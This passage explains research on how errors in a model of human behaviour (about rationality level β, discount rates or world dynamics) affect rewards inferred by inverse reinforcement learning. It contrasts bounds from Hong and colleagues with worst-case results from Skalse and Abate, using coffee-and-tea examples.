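The pessimistic result applies when actions are continuous, such as setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the observer gives one narrow band of settings a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ under every goal, but a person with one particular goal would choose it once in a million times. The divergence is only about 0.00002, yet if she chooses a setting in that band, the observer misses evidence of a billion to one for that goal. Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived and unlikely in practice.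 They may be less contrived for speech, because every exact sentence is very improbable. A language model that predicts people's words well on average can still be badly wrong about how strongly one remark favors a goal.

The optimistic result puts a limit on the error:

Average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit. The result holds only if a single reward function fits the data best and the behavior is "strongly log-concave" in the reward, with c measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but in their simulations and the spacecraft game, the inferred reward became more accurate as the behavior model got closer to the simulated or real players.

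Skalse and Abate (2024) object to these assumptions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Several reward functions usually fit the same behavior, and the numerical distance between two rewards can be misleading. If coffee is worth 0.001 more than tea to one person and 0.001 less to another, their rewards are almost equal, but they want opposite things. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank every possible policy. By this measure, if a behavior model changes smoothly with the reward, as noisy rationality does, a small error about behavior doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward.

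The coffee example helps explain why. These two people behave almost identically, so a tiny error in the behavior model can reverse the inferred preference. Choices alone don't show how much harm that reversal would do, because lowering β affects behavior in the same way as shrinking the rewards. Someone who chooses almost at random may be nearly indifferent and lose little from getting the wrong drink, or she may care a great deal and choose badly.

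Errors about how a person discounts future rewards can be worse. Suppose a reward function assigns someone 900 for entering the tea shop and −1,000 one step later. If she values rewards one step away at 90% of present ones, the two amounts cancel and have no effect on her behavior. A robot that adopts this reward function but uses 91% will count every visit as a loss of 10, which outweighs a cup of tea worth 1. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error about the discount rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward, and that the same holds for errors about how actions change the world. Whether the result extends to hyperbolic discounting, the form of present bias in Alice's case, is an open question.

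Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive limits on how much harm short-sightedness and false beliefs about the world can cause. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues require a unique reward function, which excludes hidden rewards that cancel out, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and ask for a guarantee in the worst case. An assistant choosing between coffee and tea has a short list of ordinary goals, which rules out most of the strange examples, provided the true goal is on the list.

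A wrong β is less harmful. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer who assumes noisy rationality still ranks all policies correctly if its only mistake is the value of β, and that no other mistake about the person preserves this guarantee. Identifying only the best policy is easier, and the observer can do it for anyone who takes the best action most often and sometimes takes each of the others. But the proofs assume that the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation. An assistant that has seen only one left turn lacks this knowledge, and its β determines whether it asks before bringing coffee.
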